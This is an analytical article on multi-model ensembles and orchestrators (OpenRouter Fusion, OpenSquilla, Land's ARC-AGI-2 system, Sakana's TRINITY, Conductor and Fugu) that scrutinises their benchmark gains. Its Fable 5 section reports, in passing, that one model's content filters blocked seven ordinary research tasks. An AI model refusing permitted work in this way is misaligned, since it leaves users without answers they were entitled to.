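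Users can pick the panel and the aggregator. They can also give Fusion to a model as a tool, and the model then decides which questions to use it for. Thomas says that a fused answer often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one. vLLM, a project that makes open-source software for running language models, describes an open version of the same pipeline in *Beyond One Model* (2026). This version records which models took part and what happened at each step. vLLM cites OpenRouter's scores and did not run the benchmark itself.

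### The DRACO benchmark

OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from the AI search company Perplexity. The tasks began as real requests to Perplexity's research product, chosen from cases where the user seemed unhappy with the answer (*DRACO*, 2026). A language model removed personal details and made the requests broader and more precise. One task is to find the size of the industrial automation market in Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025 and the contracts that Siemens and ABB won there.

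Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task with help from a language model. There are 39.3 criteria per task on average. About half check facts, and the others cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations. A grading model decides whether the report meets each criterion. Criterion i has a weight wᵢ, which is negative if it describes a fault, and the score is

100 × (sum of wᵢ over the criteria met) / (sum of all positive wᵢ),

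with anything below 0 counted as 0.

Suppose the positive weights for a task add up to 100. Reports A and B each score 60, and the criteria they both meet are worth 40. An aggregator that kept everything useful from both reports would score 80. A and B could even come from the same model, as long as its two runs found different facts.

The scoring also favours merged reports because it rarely deducts points for false statements. Thomas argues that the negative criteria make it hard to gain points by being verbose, because confident mistakes are penalised. But only 4.2 of the 39.3 criteria per task are negative, and only 0.4 of those concern factual accuracy. A report gets no credit for a rubric point it gets wrong, but its other false statements usually don't lower its score, so a longer report can gain more points than it risks losing.

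The size of a gain also depends on the grader. Claude Opus 4.6 with web search scored 59.8 when Gemini 3 Pro graded its reports, 42.7 when GPT-5.2 did and 70.1 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. *DRACO* describes the ranking of systems as stable across the three graders, and Thomas repeats this. But in the published scores, OpenAI's o3-based research product led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points when Gemini was the grader and trailed it by 9.3 points when Sonnet was. OpenRouter used only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which graded every report three times.

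### Opus 4.8 fused with itself

As a resampling control in the June tests, OpenRouter ran Claude Opus 4.8 twice on each task and had Opus 4.8 combine the two reports. Opus 4.8 also wrote the final answer for the other panels in this table.

| System | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 | |
| Two reports from Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | +6.7 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6 | +2.1 |
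| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | +0.7 |

The largest panel scored 9.5 points more than Opus 4.8 alone, but 6.7 of those points could be gained without a second model. Thomas concludes that much of the improvement comes from the synthesis step, although the post presents the results overall as evidence that diverse models are valuable.

The best estimate of what mixing adds is the 2.1-point difference between the second and third rows, because both systems combine two reports. This estimate may still be too high, because GPT-5.5 is the better member of the pair, with a score of 60.0 alone, and the stricter control would be GPT-5.5 fused with itself rather than Opus fused with itself. If GPT-5.5 gained 6.7 points from that, as Opus did, it would score 66.7, only 0.9 points below the mixture.

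The last 0.7 points came when a third model and a third report were added together, and OpenRouter published no score for three reports from Opus for comparison. In May, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had changed the score from 66.0 to 65.9. The larger panel did 2.4 points better on academic tasks and 2.7 points worse on general knowledge. Thomas took this as a sign that one model can hold back the others. This is plausible, because Gemini was by far the weakest of the three, scoring 43.5 alone. But the 100 tasks are spread across ten domains, and differences of two or three points on so few tasks per domain could easily be chance.

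Thomas gives no margins of error for the overall scores either. *DRACO* found that repeated grading of the same reports changed a system's average by only a few tenths of a point, but new reports or different tasks would add more variation. If the difference between two systems had a standard deviation of 15 points from task to task, its average over 100 tasks would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The gain from self-fusion would then be clearly real, but the 2.1 and 0.7 points from adding other models could be noise.

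### More searching by a single model

Self-fusion adds a second report as well as a synthesis step, and it may allow more searching than a single run. OpenRouter set a fixed limit on tool calls, and Thomas suspects it held Opus 4.8 back, because Opus does better with more time and tool use. If the limit applied to each panel member separately, two runs of Opus could search twice as much as one.

Other results suggest that search matters a great deal on these tasks. *Agentic Routing* (2026), by the developers of the AI agent harness OpenSquilla, tested Opus 4.8 alone on DRACO with two search providers. Opus scored 52.4 with DuckDuckGo and 59.1 with Brave. This 6.7-point gain is as large as OpenRouter's gain from self-fusion and required no second report or aggregator, although Opus used about two and a half times as many tokens with Brave.

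A different harness can have an even larger effect. In Perplexity's own tests, Opus 4.6 scored 59.8 with web search and a tool for running code, while Perplexity's research product built on Opus 4.6 scored 70.5. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists Opus 4.8 at 80.4 in a test by its developer, Anthropic. Anthropic ran the model at its highest effort setting, with a budget of about a million tokens per task. That score is 12 points above OpenRouter's panel of three frontier models, but Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as the grader, so the two scores are not comparable. OpenRouter's comparison lacks the run a fair test would need, which is one long run of Opus 4.8 with the same total budget as a Fusion panel and the same grader.

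### Fable 5 and the seven blocked tasks

A panel of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the aggregator, got the highest score in the June tests, 69.0. Fable 5 was the strongest single model in these tests, with 65.3, so the panel beat its best member by 3.7 points.

Both figures leave out seven tasks that Fable's content filters blocked. OpenRouter averaged the scores over the other 93 and did not substitute another model's answers. Depending on the scores for the seven missing tasks, Fable's average over all 100 could be from 60.7 to 67.7, and the panel's from 64.2 to 71.2. The 3.7-point gain still comes from a reasonable comparison, because both systems missed the same tasks. But the three-model panel without Fable completed all 100 tasks, so the 0.7-point lead of the panel with Fable over it could disappear or grow.

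OpenRouter did not publish a score for Fable fused with itself, so we can't tell how much of the 3.7-point gain came from mixing models and how much came from extra computation. Opus gained more than that from a second report of its own. Thomas also says Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for Fable, whose main strength is in long tasks that DRACO doesn't include.

### Two sets of scores for the cheap panel

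OpenRouter also tested a panel of three cheaper models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The panel's apparent gain changed greatly between May and June because two of the models, when run alone, scored far higher in June.

| System | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 43.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 42.0 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 40.6 | 60.3 |
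| Kimi K2.6 alone | 27.3 | 53.7 |
| Cheap panel | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Cheap panel's lead over its best member | 21.8 | 4.4 |

Thomas does not explain the change. The June post answers a question about DeepSeek's surprisingly high score by saying only that the limit on tool calls may have held back Opus. It doesn't mention that the same DeepSeek model had scored 40.6 two weeks earlier.

The test changed in at least one way, since the models could run commands on a computer in June but not in May. That might have helped DeepSeek and Kimi, but GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models had the same new tool and their scores hardly moved. OpenRouter had also discovered that the models' web searches were finding DRACO's grading rubric, and it blocked the sites hosting the rubric before producing the June scores. The May post doesn't mention this problem. Blocking the rubric should lower scores, however, so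 it can't explain a rise of 20 points or more.

The May runs of DeepSeek and Kimi alone may have gone wrong, for instance because the models ran out of tool calls before finishing their reports. The panel's scores fit this guess. Its three members' average score rose by 15.7 points between May and June, but the panel's score rose by only 0.9, even with a stronger aggregator. If the members had really become that much better at the task, the panel should have improved more. The OpenSquilla tests also support the June figures, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 50.3 there and GPT-5.5 scored 50.2.

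The 4.4-point gain is therefore more believable than the 21.8-point gain. Opus 4.8 also replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the aggregator in the June panel, so not all of the panel's models were cheap. When Opus aggregated two of its own reports instead of three from the cheap models, it scored 65.5, or 0.8 points higher. So the cheap models' reports were nearly as useful to Opus as its own. OpenRouter says the panel with the cheap models costs about half as much as Fable 5, which scored 0.6 points more. This saving may matter more to a buyer than any gain over the best member.

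### TrustedRouter's reproduction

TrustedRouter, which develops an open-source system for using many models, repeated the experiment within days. Its post *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion* reports 70.6 on DRACO for a panel of different models, with Opus 4.8 as the aggregator and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. TrustedRouter published the prompts, tool calls and graded answers, so others can check how it arrived at the score, while OpenRouter's posts contain only the final scores and a description of the method.

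The score is higher than any single model's in OpenRouter's tests, which fits OpenRouter's main finding that a panel can outscore its members on these tasks. It is weaker support for TrustedRouter's claim to have beaten OpenRouter's 69.0, because the claimed lead is only 1.6 points, the two companies ran their tests separately, and the 69.0 covers 93 tasks.

TrustedRouter's panel and all of OpenRouter's June panels used Opus 4.8 as the aggregator. Since Mixture-of-Agents scores depended heavily on the aggregator, users who choose a different one may not see these gains.

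### Hermes and OpenSquilla

Nous Research, the company behind the agent software Hermes, announced a similar system on 26 June 2026. According to Noqta's *Nous Research Ships Mixture of Agents 2.0 in Hermes* (2026), users choose a set of models and call the combination as if it were a single model. One model, the aggregator, writes the reply and makes the tool calls, and the others give it private advice. The aggregator can therefore carry out a task step by step, whereas Fusion's panel members each do the research separately.

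Nous claimed that its mixture was 8% better than Opus 4.8 and 11% better than GPT-5.5. The developer site Classmethod copied the scores from Nous's documentation: 0.8202 for the mixture with Opus as the aggregator, 0.7607 for Opus 4.8 alone and 0.7412 for GPT-5.5 alone. The percentages are relative, and the lead over Opus is about 6 points on a scale of 100. The test was HermesBench, Nous's internal benchmark, which had no public leaderboard when Classmethod described it, so outsiders couldn't judge whether its tasks favoured the Hermes design. None of the three scores is for a mixture of Opus with itself, and OpenRouter's control suggests that such a mixture could produce a gain this large.

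*Agentic Routing* reports an outside test of Hermes, though by a competitor. On DRACO with DuckDuckGo, the Hermes mixture scored 59.6, about 7 points more than Opus 4.8 alone. Part of the difference may come from the harness, because Opus ran in OpenSquilla's and the mixture ran in Hermes.

OpenSquilla's own mixture did slightly better, with 60.8, and used no expensive models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.7 wrote the reports, with extra samples from Gemini and Qwen, and GLM 5.2 combined them. The best member, DeepSeek, scored 50.3 alone, so the gain is 10.5 points. The mixture also beat Fable 5 at less than a third of the cost per task. Fable 5 scored 59.8 on the 94 tasks it completed.

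This gain also combines the effect of mixing models with that of extra computation. The system used about seven times as many tokens as DeepSeek alone and cost almost three times as much. Half of its reports took longer than nine minutes, and one in twenty took longer than 51 minutes. The developers did not compare it with several reports from DeepSeek alone. They also say they selected this panel, and if they did so by its results on these 100 tasks, its score is probably a little too high.

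In a further test, OpenSquilla's router chose the panel during each run. Three versions of the router scored 59.2, 59.9 and 60.3. The best version gave extra weight to models that had failed on different tasks from one another in the past. It beat the standard router by 1.1 points, which the developers call direct evidence that such variety helps. The evidence is weak, because each version was run only once on 100 tasks.

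Better search reduced the advantage of combining models. OpenSquilla's mixture led Opus 4.8 by 8.5 points with DuckDuckGo and by 5.0 points with Brave (64.1 to 59.1). Combining several models' reports may partly make up for poor search, because one model may find a source that another misses. A single model with a better search tool finds more of those sources itself.

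## Several models searching for solutions to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark has one right answer and comes with solved examples, each a pair of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. A system can use the examples to check some of its own attempts, which it can't easily do with a research report. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) aims for puzzles that nobody can memorise in advance and that need only elementary knowledge. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, ten times as long as on the first version, ARC-AGI-1.

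A model can write its proposed rule as a program, and the system can run that program on the examples. The system can reject a program that gets an example wrong without knowing the answer to the puzzle, so generating hundreds of programs and filtering them is worthwhile.

Passing the examples is weaker evidence that a solution is correct, because several rules may fit them but give different answers on the new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle whose examples show water flowing downwards. One of its test grids adds walls that block the flow, and most attempts ignored them. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists the excessive success of brute-force search on ARC-AGI-1 among the reasons for designing ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take more steps of reasoning.

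### Sakana AI's tree search

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI published a search method called Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS). The company later moved on to a trained orchestrator, announced in *Sakana Fugu*.

The search begins when a model writes a program for the puzzle. The system runs the program on the puzzle's examples and scores it by the share it gets right. At each later step, the system either has a model write a new program or returns to an earlier one to improve it. To choose, it uses Thompson sampling: it keeps a probability distribution for the score each option would produce, draws one random number from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest number. If the system returns to an earlier program, it chooses again between requesting a new revision and continuing from an existing one.

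In the version with several models, the system then chooses which model will write the next program, using the same kind of draw with a separate distribution for each model. If the model is revising an earlier program, it sees that program and its results on the examples. The system uses the new program's score to update its estimates for that model and for all the earlier programs that led to the new one.

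Suppose a puzzle has three examples, and the first program gets two right while the second gets none. The system will usually revise the first program. If the next five revisions all fail, the system lowers its estimate for that branch and requests new programs more often. It adapts its choice of model in the same way. Unlike a router, it can measure how well each model is doing on the puzzle and give more calls to the best one.

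Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a test on the 120 public evaluation puzzles, with up to 250 model calls for each. Repeated attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini produced a correct program for 23% of the puzzles. Using o4-mini with a search method called AB-MCTS raised this to 27.5%, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to the search raised it to just over 30%. The search method added 4.5 points, and the extra models added about three points, or three to four puzzles. A full resampling control would also run the search with each of the other two models alone. On one puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini reached the right answer by working from an incorrect program that o4-mini had written.

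These percentages count a puzzle as solved if any of the 250 attempts was right. As with the routing oracle, more attempts raise the score even if the system can't identify the correct one. Contestants may submit only two answers per puzzle. When Sakana AI chose two with a simple rule that favoured high-scoring programs from late in the search, the three-model system solved 23 puzzles (19.2%), although it had found correct programs for at least 36. The post gives no two-answer score for o4-mini alone, so we can't tell whether mixing models increased the number of correct submissions.

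The advantage of the search over plain resampling also depends on the number of calls. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, tested single models on puzzles from the older ARC-AGI, with two answers submitted. With 128 calls to GPT-4o, repeated attempts scored 15.0%, three versions of AB-MCTS scored 12.3% to 14.0%, and repeatedly revising one answer scored 8.7%. In a test of DeepSeek-V3 with up to 512 calls, the score from repeated attempts levelled off, while the AB-MCTS score kept improving and overtook it.

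### Land's twenty-nine candidates

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system that makes far fewer attempts and puts more work into choosing between them. It generates up to 29 candidate answers per test grid: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. The models work from a text version of the grids for eight candidates and from a picture for ten, and they write a program for each of the other eleven. Land found that slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, possibly because exact pictures led the models to read the grid cell by cell.

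The system starts with eight candidates and stops there if they largely agree. Otherwise it generates the rest. Three separate runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each judge reads all the candidates together with their reasoning, then gives two points to its first choice and one point to its second. A judge may also propose a grid that no candidate gave. The system submits the two grids with the most points.

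ARC Prize, the nonprofit organisation that runs the benchmark, tested the system and announced the result on 3 February 2026. The table shows Land's system and some other entries on the leaderboard at that time.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high setting | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
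| GPT-5.2, extra-high setting (best member) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

The system scored 20.0 points higher than its best member and 18.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was outside the pool. Land's abstract attributes the 54.0% to Gemini 3 Pro alone, but the score came from a system that the company Poetiq built around that model to refine its answers. Land's result comes from a single run on 120 puzzles, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the lead is too large to be due to chance.

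The system also cost about 20 times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 alone. Part of that money was probably wasted on failed calls. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors, and Land suspects the official run had similar problems. The public run cost $19.69 per puzzle, still ten times the price of GPT-5.2.

### What the judges added

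The 120 puzzles in the public run contain 167 grids to solve, because some puzzles have more than one test grid. At least one candidate was right for 144 grids, and the system solved 128. According to Land, the judges' selections solved seven more grids than submitting the two most common answers would have, and synthesis solved one more. Voting alone would therefore have solved about 120 grids, or 72%. Most of the improvement over a single answer seems to come from generating many candidates rather than from judging them.

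The judges were most useful when the right answer was rare. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another wrong grid, and only one was right. The candidates agreed on the main rule but differed on what happens at the edge of the grid. The judges used the two guesses to cover both possibilities, so one guess was correct.

On another puzzle, the first eight candidates all made the same mistake. The puzzle has a key that matches symbols to colours, and the models assumed the key worked as it did in the examples, but the test grid required the reverse. Because the candidates agreed, the system stopped early and submitted a wrong answer. It stopped early on 37 grids and solved the other 36.

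Mixing models did not help with the judging. In an informal test by Land, a panel of one judge each from GPT-5.2, Gemini and Opus did worse than three GPT-5.2 judges. This fits the finding of Li, Lin and colleagues that a weaker member can hurt a system more than its variety helps.

### The missing single-model run

Land never ran the system with one of its models removed, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point gain came from mixing models and how much came from spending more. GPT-5.2 produced nearly three quarters of the candidates and judged all of them. It also worked from text, pictures and code, which means that much of the variety came from presenting the same puzzle to one model in different ways.

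Records of the public run show that Opus was the only model with the right answer on at most two of the 130 grids for which the system generated all 29 candidates. Opus supplied one of the eight text candidates, and only two of these grids had a correct text candidate but no correct candidate from pictures or code. Gemini may have contributed more, since it supplied seven candidates, including four of the ten from pictures. Six grids had a correct answer only among the picture candidates, but GPT-5.2 produced the other six picture candidates and may have supplied those correct answers instead.

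Land explains that such tests were too expensive because a full run costs about $2,400. A rough version would be cheaper because the candidates already exist. Someone could delete the Gemini and Opus candidates and rerun only the judges, which cost $309 in the original run. For a fair resampling control, they would also need to replace the eight deleted candidates with new ones from GPT-5.2.

Poetiq's later work is the closest available substitute. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq's system reached 75% with GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting. Poetiq measured this score itself, and it is not an official result on hidden puzzles, so it is best compared with the 76.1% that Land measured on the public set. The two systems differ in many ways, but their similar scores suggest that extra computation and a good harness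 can produce most of Land's gain without a second company's model.

### Official testing and later models

Land's 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles is stronger evidence than the 76.1% on the public ones, because Land had adjusted the system using the latter. ARC Prize bases official scores on the semi-private set, which it does not publish. The set is only semi-private because the puzzles pass through the servers of companies such as OpenAI, which must agree not to keep the data. Land's system had to change for this test because OpenAI's no-storage mode did not let models run and correct their programs during an attempt. This may explain part of the three-point drop.

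Official testing also runs the system and its best member on the same hidden puzzles and records the cost of each. Vendors' own tables, such as those from OpenRouter and Nous Research, lack this outside check. A panel of outside academics audits the testing in ARC Prize's verification programme. Five AI companies help pay to develop the next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, so ARC Prize is not entirely independent of the companies it tests.

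Land's system, submitted on 15 December 2025 and officially announced seven weeks later, led only briefly. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came within four points of Land's score, with a self-reported 69.2% in There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* list. About nine days after the announcement, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, a score that IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, also lists. Deep Think comes from one company, but it may use far more computation than an ordinary model call. The preview version on the February leaderboard scored 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle, about twice the cost of Land's system.

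Ordinary models soon passed Land's score too. Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, and OpenAI reported 85.0% for GPT-5.5 on 23 April. These are the companies' own figures, and Land's system used older models, available in December. Land's method might have scored higher with the newer models, although Land expected its lead over its best member to shrink as models improved.

Systems built around models also kept improving. IntuitionLabs lists scores of 97.9% for a system from Confluence Lab and 95.1% for one from Imbue, both higher than those of the single models it names. Poetiq's work with GPT-5.2 shows that such a system can use just one model.

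## Sakana's Fugu, a model trained to direct other models

Sakana AI's tree search for ARC-AGI-2 identified which model was doing best while working on a puzzle. The company's Fugu models learn this in advance from a large collection of training tasks. They are orchestrators that look like ordinary models to the customer but pass the work to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

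Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions, Fugu and Fugu Ultra, both available since June. Fugu calls one model at a time and responds quickly, while Fugu Ultra can use several models on the same request and takes longer. Fugu builds on TRINITY and Fugu Ultra builds on the Conductor, both methods that the company's researchers published in 2025.

### TRINITY and its three roles

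*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds a coordinator from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model far smaller than the ones it directs. At each turn, the coordinator reads the question and everything the other models have written so far, then picks a model and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans the solution or criticises it, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

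A small layer added to the coordinator turns its internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers, into ten scores, one for each of the seven models and three roles. The chosen model then receives a short prompt for its role, which the coordinator does not write. Training changes only this layer and some scaling factors inside Qwen3-0.6B, fewer than 20,000 numbers in total.

The training signal is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Xu and colleagues used an evolutionary search called sep-CMA-ES. If θ is the list of trainable numbers, each generation consists of 32 variants

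θₖ = θ + σDzₖ,

where zₖ is random noise, σ sets the overall size of the changes, and D scales each number separately. Every variant coordinates 16 runs, and its fitness is the share of runs that end in a right answer. The search moves θ towards a weighted average of the fittest variants and repeats the process.

The evolutionary search suits a problem in which each number has only a tiny effect on a right-or-wrong result. It averaged 70% on four benchmarks, while REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 37% with a comparable budget. Training the coordinator to imitate the best choice of model for each question gave 66%, but that version chose a model only once per question.

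The pool consists of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller open models. One of the open models, Qwen3-32B, counts as two members because it can answer with or without extended reasoning.

Xu and colleagues chose the model pool and the four training benchmarks together. They compared combinations and looked for the one where using the best model for each benchmark would reduce errors most, compared with using one model for everything. That makes sense for training a coordinator, but it probably makes the reported gains larger than they would be on tasks chosen for other reasons. The Conductor uses the same pool and benchmarks.

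### The Conductor and its written plans

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained the Conductor, a model with seven billion parameters, to write a plan for each question. The plan has up to five steps and consists of three lists: which model takes each step, what that model should do, and which earlier answers it receives. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to develop an algorithm and gave its answer to a second model to implement. It can also have two models work without receiving each other's answers and a third compare the results. The user receives the answer from the last step.

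Unlike TRINITY, the Conductor writes the whole plan before any other model answers. A later version can read the final answer and write a second plan, which raised its average on three benchmarks from 61.9% to 63.0%.

A plan earns a reward of 0 if the system can't read it, 0.5 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. For each training question, the Conductor writes 64 plans, and the system runs them all. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares each plan's reward r with the others':

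A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 16 of the 64 plans give the right answer and the other 48 run but give a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so A is +1.73 for the correct plans and −0.58 for the others. Training makes plans with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Nielsen and colleagues trained on 960 problems for 200 rounds of 256 plans, or about 51,000 plans.

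The Conductor learned to write longer plans for harder tasks. It typically used one or two steps for multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three or four for programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The written instructions also mattered most for programming. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that told every model simply to solve the question, and it scored 5.7 points lower on LiveCodeBench and less than one point lower on each of the other three benchmarks.

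GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote plans without special training. With only the three strongest models in the pool, Gemini's plans averaged 71.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 75.6% for the trained Conductor's. Most of this gap comes from LiveCodeBench, and the Conductor's training included an earlier release of that benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), which were new to the Conductor, Gemini's plans did as well as the Conductor's.

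### The same methods with one model in every role

In their tests, both papers limited answers to 4,096 tokens and kept built-in reasoning to the minimum each model allows. The table compares the results with Nielsen and colleagues' scores for single models. RLPR is a set of general reasoning questions.

| System | MATH-500 | MMLU | RLPR | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone (best member) | 85.30 | 91.53 | 39.57 | 40.14 | 64.14 |
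| GPT-5 alone | 74.45 | 89.79 | 33.13 | 57.50 | 63.72 |
| TRINITY, Gemini in every turn | 83.05 | 79.41 | 43.00 | 46.51 | 62.99 |
| TRINITY, GPT-5 in every turn | 75.66 | 90.74 | 37.87 | 59.54 | 65.95 |
| TRINITY | 88.00 | 91.56 | 40.72 | 61.46 | 70.44 |
| Conductor | 89.33 | 93.14 | 42.63 | 64.29 | 72.35 |

On average, TRINITY scored 6.3 points higher than the best member, and the Conductor scored 8.2 points higher. The two rows with a single model in every turn are controls for resampling. TRINITY beat the better control by 4.5 points, so mixing models clearly helped under these conditions.

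Much of that advantage comes from matching models to benchmarks. Using GPT-5 in every turn for MMLU and LiveCodeBench, and Gemini in every turn for the other two benchmarks, would average 69.1%, only 1.4 points below TRINITY. The coordinator's internal states contain the information needed for this matching, since a simple classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on them identified the benchmark correctly every time. Li and colleagues suspected that ordinary routers gain in the same way, by recognising broad subjects.

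As a simpler control, Xu and colleagues took a majority vote over five answers from Gemini to each MMLU question. The vote scored 91.57%, practically the same as TRINITY. The Conductor scored about 1.5 points higher than such a vote and cost less per question.

The Conductor's lead over the best member fell from 8.2 points to 1.1 when the models could reason at length. Without the tight limits, the Conductor averaged 80.5% on the same four benchmarks, and GPT-5, now the best member, averaged 79.4%. The lead shrank partly because GPT-5 already scored 99.0% on MATH-500, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The tight limits may also favour orchestrators, because a system that can call several models gets several times as much space to work out an answer. Giving Gemini 20,000 tokens instead of 4,096 raised its average by 3.5 points.

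Even with the longer limits, TRINITY still beat GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, scoring 86.2% to GPT-5's 83.8%, a difference of about four questions out of 175. It needed more than two turns to do this, since it scored only 82.3% with a maximum of two.

Nielsen and colleagues also ran a single-model control with the longer limits, on three benchmarks that the Conductor had not trained on. The Conductor averaged 69.8% with GPT-5 in every step and 72.9% with the full pool, while GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6%. The 3.1-point gap between the two versions of the Conductor may overstate the benefit of mixing models, because GPT-5 is the best member only on AIME, where the two versions tied. On GPQA-Diamond and BigCodeBench (programming), Gemini alone beat the GPT-5-only version. A fair control for those two benchmarks would have used Gemini in every step, but the paper doesn't include one.

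### How a request travels through Fugu

Fugu keeps TRINITY's small selection layer but drops the roles. It reads the request, scores the models in the pool, and sends the request to the one with the highest score. It does this without generating text, so the choice adds little delay. For a single question, Fugu is therefore a router. In a long programming task, it chooses again at every turn, so it can switch models partway through.

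Training had two stages. In the first, Sakana AI ran every model several times on questions with known answers and calculated each model's average reward r̄. It turned the averages into target probabilities,

p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ/τ),

and trained Fugu to reproduce them. For example, if three models are right on 90%, 80% and 20% of attempts and τ is 0.1, the targets are about 73%, 27% and 0.1%. Fugu thus learns that the second model is nearly as good as the first, which a label naming only the best model would hide. In the second stage, the evolutionary search from TRINITY adjusted Fugu on complete tasks in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, where the only reward was for finishing the task. According to Sakana AI, some models that plan well are less reliable at editing files or using tools, and this stage teaches Fugu the difference.

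Like the Conductor, Fugu Ultra writes plans of up to five steps, and it learned from the same rewards. Sakana AI names Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as models in Fugu Ultra's pool. The main addition is support for tools. Any model in the plan may run commands or edit files on the user's computer, so the system records which model made each tool call and returns the result to that model.

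Within one plan, a model has access only to its own tool calls and the earlier answers that the plan gives it. Sakana AI found that without this separation, the first model to act set the direction for all the others, and their work became redundant. When the user sends another message and Fugu Ultra writes a new plan, the models have access to all the tool calls from earlier plans, so they don't have to repeat them.

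In one test task, Fugu Ultra had to set up a server for Python packages. It assigned GPT-5.5 to build the server, and GPT-5.5 reported that it was reachable. Opus 4.8 then looked for weaknesses and found that GPT-5.5's check had reached a different server, which had been left running by mistake. GPT-5.5 used this finding to finish the job.

Fugu Ultra also chooses which model combines the answers, while Mixture-of-Agents and Fusion use a fixed aggregator. On a question about a computer game, Gemini and GPT-5.5 each gave a partly wrong answer, and a second call to Gemini combined the correct parts. On a geometry question, Gemini and Opus disagreed about one number, and GPT-5.5 settled it by redoing the calculation. GPT-5.5 mostly solved that problem afresh, so it might have succeeded without the other two answers. Sakana AI picked these examples to illustrate successful strategies, so they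 don't show how often such strategies work.

### Fugu Ultra against its best member

The technical report gives scores on eleven benchmarks. Sakana AI ran Fugu and Fugu Ultra itself but took most of the other scores from the models' developers, public leaderboards, or the testing companies Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. The last column shows where the best member's score came from.

| Benchmark | Fugu | Fugu Ultra | Best member | Fugu Ultra's margin | Source of best member's score |
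|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | +4.5 | Developer |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | +3.9 | Developer or leaderboard |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +4.7 | Vals AI |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 87.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | +2.4 | Sakana AI |
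| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | +0.2 | Developer or Artificial Analysis |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 85.1 | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) | +2.4 | Sakana AI |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +1.2 | Developer |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −0.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 21.7 | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) | 0 | Leaderboard |
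| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 74.7 | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) | −1.0 | Artificial Analysis |
| MRCR v2 (finding passages in long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | −1.2 | Developer |

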